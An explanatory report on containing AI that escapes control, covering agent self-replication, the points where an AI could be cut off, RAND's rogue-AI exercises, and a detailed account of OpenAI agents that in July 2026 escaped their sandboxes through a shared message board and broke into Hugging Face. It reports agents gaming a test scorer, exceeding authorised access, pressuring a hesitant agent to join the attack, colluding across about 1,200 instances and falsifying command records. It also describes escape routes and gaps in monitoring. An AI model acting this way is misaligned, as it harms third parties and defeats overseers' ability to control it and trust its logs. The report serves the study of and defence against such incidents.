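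### Agents that leave the model behind

Both men were discussing an AI that moves to new hardware. An agent can also act on many machines without moving its weights, as OpenAI's agents did in July. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes how such agents might copy themselves.

The post's example is OpenClaw, a free program that turns a model into a long-running agent and became very popular in early 2026. A few text files, totaling about 50 KB, define each agent's personality and aims. To reproduce, an agent could use its owner's hosting account to create a server, download OpenClaw, copy the text files across and start the program. Like the original, the new agent would send its requests to a company that runs the model. Even with its notes and history, the agent would probably be less than a millionth the size of a large model's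 weights.

Thickstun's objection is weak here because almost any server would do, and some hosting companies offer small ones free. But Aguirre's "they can't unplug you" doesn't apply, because the company running the model receives every request and can refuse to answer. An agent could then switch to another company, or to an open-weight model on a machine whose owner isn't checking. It could also break a task into requests that each look harmless.

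The post's author expects such agents to be a nuisance comparable to computer viruses, mainly through scams, spam and wasted computing power, and much less dangerous than a model that has taken its own weights. That seems right as long as the agents depend on models that a few companies control. They would also be easier to make, so they may well appear first.

### Who could cut it off

The developer is best placed to act while the model is still on its own machines. Since July OpenAI has set up a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This works only if the monitor detects the behaviour. When Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks,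 it caught eight every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes. A developer can also cancel an agent's passwords and access keys, but only those it knows about. Once a copy of the weights is running elsewhere, the developer can't switch that copy off.

A cloud provider or data centre can shut down any server it operates, but it has to know which one the AI is using. An agent that only sends requests to a model looks much like any other web application. A full copy of the model uses more computing power, but so do the provider's legitimate AI customers. An operator might also refuse to act, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a court order would take time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, which would extend control to machines held by other people. Countries with access to the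 chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips, and it would have to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass it.

Payment firms can block cards and close accounts, which would stop an AI that rents its hardware with ordinary payments. Cryptocurrency is harder to control. The companies behind some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but no company can freeze Bitcoin. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources in general. An AI running on stolen hardware would not have to pay for it, so payment firms could not stop it.

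Network operators can disconnect a machine or block its traffic. This was fairly simple with the Slammer worm because its traffic was distinctive. An agent's encrypted requests look like ordinary web traffic, and keyword filters can't read them. Isolating a whole data centre would mean blocking every route into it, and those routes belong to many private companies. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to compel these companies as ill-suited, untested or both.

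Colgan and colleagues list cutting the power as a last resort. They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly, and that backup generators might keep it running anyway. In two recent cases, data centres stayed on after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It would probably fail if the AI could set itself up elsewhere faster than people could detect it and issue an order.

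Each of these organisations controls only part of what a loose AI would use, and removing some copies could leave the best-hidden ones to multiply. Emotet was spreading again within a year of the police operation against it, although human criminals revived it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says nobody could enforce a shutdown because nobody has the authority to bring the parties together. The Conficker Working Group operated without such authority, but it formed about three months after the worm appeared.

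## RAND's exercises and plans for a rogue AI

Since 2025, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, has rehearsed with current and former officials a scenario in which an AI copies itself every few hours. Such an AI would leave officials far less time to organise a response than the Conficker worm did. RAND's researchers have also examined what the most drastic responses would involve.

### Working backwards from an invented crisis

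Planners invent a crisis when they have no real one to study. In RAND's "Day After" format, players act as a committee, hear about an emergency in stages and argue over what to do. In a step RAND calls backcasting, some groups then work backwards to identify earlier actions that could have prevented the emergency or limited the damage.

The argument for doing this with AI is that governments will probably make much of their policy under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of very advanced AI are too uncertain for the United States to deal with them mainly in advance. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives examples from other fields, such as the September 11 attacks, which led President George W. Bush to reverse his plan to reduce American commitments abroad.

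A game can reveal a question that no player can answer, or two measures that can't both be taken, which is useful even if the crisis never happens. But the designers invented the crisis, so the game isn't evidence that it is likely. Nor does the game test whether the measures players request would work. Those requests also depend on the scenario. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on AI and biological threats, for example, the players' top request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. A planner who ran only one of these games could easily assume that its players' requests apply to other crises too.

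### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

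In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so the players must guess their motives.

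Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only the fourth group was all officials, and the third had one official among its 12 players. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what people who study national security and AI worry about than of what a real cabinet would do.

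Every group argued over who had launched the attack. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move first elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A committee that guessed wrong in the first week could therefore start a war with China when it most needed China's help. Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

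When the players discussed shutdowns, they wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate such a shutdown. For a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled the software might ignore a command.

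Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment needed for the response.

The players mainly asked for a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure with backups and secure communications, and a detailed plan written before any crisis. They also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI. Many thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but that is weak evidence, because the designers had already put the agents everywhere. The finding about attribution is stronger because it would apply to any serious cyberattack in which China was a suspect, with or without an AI. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may get some of the capabilities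 they asked for, which would at least show whether they could use them.

Players suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who co-wrote the report, later examined the extreme end of that range.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which RAND published in November as paper PEA4361-1, assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. Vermeer looked for measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excludes most of what a network administrator would try first, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating infected networks, though Vermeer expects such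 measures to be critical in any real response.

**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below, ideally destroying the computers the AI runs on. The fastest part of the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and beyond a certain size a bigger bomb hardly raises that figure. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could ruin small components. However, a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would reduce the voltage to 50, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres offer especially good shielding.

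One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take about 150 explosions. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

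The pulse might do more damage to power grids than to shielded computers. That could cut off electricity to the AI, but also to the people fighting it, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would probably be better.

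**A global internet shutdown** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and its copies from coordinating. One method uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and automatic monitoring would probably begin to reverse the change.

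Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day. A more serious problem is that software can connect without using names. The Code Red worm found computers to infect by numerical address in 2001, and a capable AI could do the same.

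Cutting the physical connections would be harder to get around but much harder to carry out. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another. Operators run or plan more than 600 undersea cables, and traffic can also travel over satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect the internet completely and quickly enough to be useful.

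Each of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations, but leave the AI on every machine it already occupied. People would then have to remove it without the internet, a difficulty that disconnected sites also faced with the Morris worm. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or the domain name system might be feasible, but doubts that they would stop a clever AI.

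Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be sent against a rogue AI, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin", an idea he adapted from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. The vermin would also need to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI, so people might struggle to remove them afterwards. A built-in kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

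A hunter/killer good enough to win might need so much independence that its makers would lose control of it too. They could, however, give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative. A much simpler precedent, the Welchia worm released in August 2003, deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic disrupted networks.

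Vermeer suggests that officials could combine the three options, perhaps starting with a hunter/killer, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse for last. But a hunter/killer that travels over the internet can't reach new machines once the internet is off.

He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential. That conclusion depends partly on the conditions he set. He points out that if countries had planned together beforehand, the United States would not need a measure it could carry out alone, and local and national authorities could take many smaller actions.

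### How the press told it

Vermeer called his paper a preliminary examination. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) called it "groundbreaking" and said that humanity lacked reliable "ultimate weapons" against runaway AI.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which Joshua Keating wrote in January 2026, is much more careful. Keating describes the drawbacks of each option and reports Vermeer's view that an extinction-level AI catastrophe is improbable. He also describes a 1962 American nuclear test over the Pacific whose pulse knocked out streetlights and telephones in Hawaii. But he presents the three options as the ones experts suggest most often, and doesn't mention that Vermeer had left local measures out of the study. When Vermeer says, "We have only bad options left to us", he is talking about an AI that has already spread around the world, but a reader could easily think he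 means any rogue AI.

112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a rewrite of the Vox article, lists the three measures as "proposed response options". Vermeer also calls them proposed options, but his paper is an assessment of whether they would work rather than a response plan, and he endorses none of them. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how effective they would be.

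### Detection, escalation and recovery

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) start much earlier in a crisis. Their July RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and developers had no shared way to analyse loss of control and did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own systems, with few outside checks. There was also no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

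RAND researchers recommend that developers write procedures for escalating a problem, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. They say governments should consider requiring incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. Both should agree on what counts as loss of control. OpenAI's late alert in the Hugging Face intrusion supports the emphasis on detection.

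The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. Officials could watch for these, but a system that deceives people well would be the hardest to catch.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher, deals with what happens after detection. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University who also reviewed Vermeer's paper, separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. For accidents, he recommends a circuit breaker, an automatic interruption that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. For an AI that resists, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in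 place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending in another AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing facilities, with international help | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
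| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. That is sensible for a slow-moving incident, but if an AI's reach doubles every few hours, officials who wait for that much damage will act too late. They would need to compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the damage they expect from the incident.

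An AI might survive containment by splitting its weights among household devices and leaving behind a simple program that restarts it at signs in the news that restrictions are easing. People would therefore have to remove the AI before restoring services, and then repair the harm done by both the AI and the shutdown. To make this easier, Gruetzemacher wants investment now in food and medicine supplies, backup power, and manual controls for shutting down power stations. Leaders would also be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew their country could survive it.

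In this scheme, a developer could handle many Class 0 incidents alone, while Class 2 measures would require the highest political authority. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and international coordination, though he considers both essential. He also doesn't explain how officials would tell an accident from an AI that was resisting them, which they would need to do before choosing between a quick reset and a long campaign. RAND's players faced a similar problem when they had to respond without knowing who had attacked. Gruetzemacher considers the most thorough and specific earlier plan to be *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

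### What governments have adopted

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

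In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee followed with emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The committee also made preventing loss of control one of the principles in its non-binding safety framework. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's AI rules still mainly address harmful content and security problems, and the country's preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped. They describe no plan for removing an AI that has already spread across the internet.

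The European Union, California and New York have adopted deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Prompt reports would help with detection, but officials would still have to decide what to switch off and on whose authority. A bill before Congress would require a kill switch on advanced AI.

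Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that Australia's crisis framework should cover AI explicitly, because officials might otherwise rely on cyberattack arrangements that don't suit an AI crisis. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting international agreements in advance and setting up diplomatic back channels, much as RAND's players wanted with China.

### Real gaps and distractions

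The extreme scenario exposed real gaps. Officials would need to identify an attacker quickly and shut down machines selectively even if the attacker were a person. A less frightening exercise might have revealed the same gaps, but it would have put less pressure on the players to choose between confronting China and asking for its help. Vermeer's paper is useful mainly for showing how poor the drastic options are. Neither the exercise nor the paper is evidence that a globally distributed rogue AI is likely.

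The press gave the nuclear option more attention than its prospects deserved, but the measures companies have introduced are fairly ordinary. Besides its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. That would be a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the login details an agent needs. Such tools deal with the kind of misbehaviour that has already happened, but they would not stop an AI running on stolen hardware.

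AI companies' own planning may be more of a distraction. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning includes tests of worst cases, but Curi reports that it concentrates on educating members of Congress so that the companies can shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it doesn't treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

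## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI had to work out who was behind a real attack and which machines to switch off, as the players in RAND's exercise had practised doing. Hugging Face detected the intruder first but could not identify it. Four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

Most of the detail comes from two reports published on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. A researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, co-wrote it. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period METR could examine (June 26 to July 13) and could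 remove non-public information. The three investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### The message board

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by giving it a sandbox with no internet access. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, the internal service agents used to install software packages. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that also lacked a file it needed wrote a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

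By May 26, agents had used information on the board to help them find a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. The internal team that noticed the forbidden access around then had also seen an agent using the board.

OpenAI had two more chances to act. On June 26 agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the test and to the improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders found signs of a takeover, closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

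OpenAI already had information that could have stopped the agents. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of the board or its importance. They repaired the software but left in place the conditions that had led agents to attack it. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

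### The break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, so it could measure the most the models could do. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unnamed research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams.

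Agents rebuilt the message board on July 8 by writing messages in folder names. On July 9 they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose passwords, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands on the servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers.

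Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attacker took between July 9 and July 13, according to the company's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. That is about one action every 22 seconds, day and night. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed, but an attacker that makes so many attempts can still succeed.

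### Trying to pass a test

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible.

The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of the difference is probably because agents stop once they solve a task but may keep working if they can't, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

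OpenAI classifies what followed as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so a model that scores well by cheating becomes more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI found examples in its own training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning from a run that had helped produce the research model, and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on. That supports the idea that training made the problem worse, but it doesn't show how much of July's behaviour came from training.

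Accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face have changed. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had been after the test's solutions, and Hugging Face drew the same conclusion from its logs. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR's account is better supported because it relies on what the agents wrote at the time. According to OpenAI's summary, the company's scorer never made that check, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

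The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI's summary also quotes agents that refused to take part, some of which called the attack unethical. METR's figures suggest that refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

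OpenAI later found in experiments that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received in July, so readers can't compare it with ChatGPT's standard instructions.

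### Damage and clean-up

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They also copied some private data into public datasets. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

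The intrusion could have done much more damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, and had cut the agents off by July 13. Its staff then tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

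OpenAI's agents meanwhile continued to attack OpenAI. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders began stopping the tests only at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took over an underlying machine and created an administrator account. An agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is meant to prevent such a delay.

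On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 the company had reported shutting down the research model's family and had locked away its weights. Six days later it found another version running and shut it down. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to shut down every version it has reported, even though all of them were on its own systems.

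The legal consequences are still unclear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Bills followed in Congress. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since the Morris worm was also an experiment that got out of the laboratory. The cases differ in intent, because Morris's conviction rested on a deliberate intrusion, and nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

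### What left OpenAI and what stayed

In the July event, the agents broke out and then broke into other companies' machines, where they ran scripts. It was not a full escape, because the models stayed at OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report lists credentials, source code and data among the things the agents took. It does not report that they took model weights, or that a copy of either model ran anywhere else. The evidence is thinnest for the days after July 13, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's investigation stopped at that date and did not cover the extent of the security breach. The account of the last week depends on OpenAI's investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

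The agents were trying to improve their scores, which is another reason to doubt that they copied themselves out. Only OpenAI's scorer could assign those scores, and a copy running elsewhere would not have raised them. A copy might have been useful to an agent with a different task.

### The intrusion and the film plot

| | In the films | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Survival or power | A passing score on a test |
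| Coordination | A single mind | About 1,200 agents sharing a message board |
| Copying | The AI copies itself across the network | No reported copying of weights |
| Speed | Worldwide almost at once | About 30 hours from finding login tokens to running commands at Hugging Face |
| Detection | The heroes learn what they are fighting | Hugging Face detected the attack but not its source |
| Shutdown | One decisive act, or none that works | Many separate repairs by two companies |

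The agents carried out the intrusion for a test score, so the films seem least accurate about motive. This is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same losses if the agents had been seeking power, and its staff had to respond before anyone knew the motive.

The agent that coordinated others most like a film villain was one METR calls PHASEONE[big], after a partly redacted name the agent chose for itself. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of the work assignments on the board. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the others. But agents also got in one another's way, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. The 1,200 agents that used the board were a small minority of the "tens of thousands"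 OpenAI had launched, no more than 6 per cent if that phrase means at least 20,000.

The intrusion was slow compared with the Slammer worm, but Slammer could use only one method. Hugging Face's analysts thought the main advantage of AI agents was that they could test many routes and quickly replace any that failed.

The way the intrusion was detected is surprisingly close to *Terminator 3*, in which the generals ask Skynet for help against Skynet's own virus. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

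The agents also falsified evidence, as the Entity does in *Dead Reckoning*, but on a smaller scale. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. These were small tests, and in the reasoning METR read, the agents always aimed to fool the automatic scorer, never a person. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if METR's transcripts differ from those logs, but METR believed it had the real record. The disagreement matters because monitoring depends on accurate logs.

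### Other incidents that summer and autumn

The intrusion led other developers to search their own records. Willison (2026), a software developer, lists the results on his blog under the tag "accidental-cyberattacks". According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had already disclosed a separate case on July 20, when it said it had paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub.

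In most of the other cases, the models already had a way onto the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed Meta's incident, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. OpenAI also reported that a model had attacked a real website because it had the same address as a fictional target. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 test attempts in late July. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes.

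Anthropic first described its three cases as closer to operational failures, because its models had been told they were in a simulation. In a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A configuration error made the incident possible but does not explain why the model ignored the signs. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in any of its cases. It also found a fourth case, from January, but nothing else as serious in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts.

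More incidents came to light in the autumn. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, and had used public wikis as message boards. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted forms on other organisations' websites, and the New York Times reported that these included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

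Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Each time, the model stopped once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July but saw no need to announce them because the model had done no harm. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. A count of known incidents therefore depends partly on which companies have searched their records and published what they found.

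## The dispute over calling it "rogue AI"

On July 21, OpenAI published its first statement about the Hugging Face intrusion, titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The statement did not call the models rogue or say they had escaped, but by the next day several large news organisations were reporting that OpenAI had said its AI "went rogue".

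### Where the word came from

The headline of BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* (2026) puts quotation marks only around "unprecedented", which is OpenAI's word. The BBC supplied "went rogue", and the article's first sentence added that OpenAI had "lost control" of the models. Neither phrase appears in the company's post. Fatimah, at Deutsche Welle, also reported that OpenAI said its models "went rogue", and Scientific American attributed the claim to the post itself. Fatimah quoted OpenAI as calling its sandbox a "tightly controlled digital testing ground", but the wording in the post, at least in its present form, is "highly isolated environment".

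The Associated Press was more careful at first. O'Brien (2026) avoided "rogue" in the headline and opening sentence of *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*. "On its own" was still a paraphrase, but Hugging Face had described its attacker as autonomous on July 16, before it knew whose agent it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer then ran an AP explainer under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), which presents OpenAI as shifting the blame to its models.

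Fortune changed its wording within a day. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, took "cheat" from the company and added "secretly". The headline on Nolan's article the next day used "went rogue", although she explained that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. Two weeks later Ahmed (2026), the magazine's editorial director for Europe, asked in *‘Going rogue’* whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Axios had avoided the word "rogue" from the start.

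| Account | Wording | Source of the wording | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "security incident during model evaluation" | The company | Nobody in the title, mostly the models in the text |
| BBC News | "went rogue", "lost control" | Journalists | The models, and OpenAI for losing control |
| Fatimah | "went rogue" | Journalists, credited to OpenAI | The models |
| O’Brien | "on its own" | Journalists, close to Hugging Face's account | The AI system |
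| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "blamed" | Journalists | OpenAI, for shifting the blame |
| Kahn and Forlini | "secretly broke out", "cheat" | Journalists, except for "cheat" | The models |
| Axios | "caused by one of its models" | Journalists | OpenAI's model, and so OpenAI |

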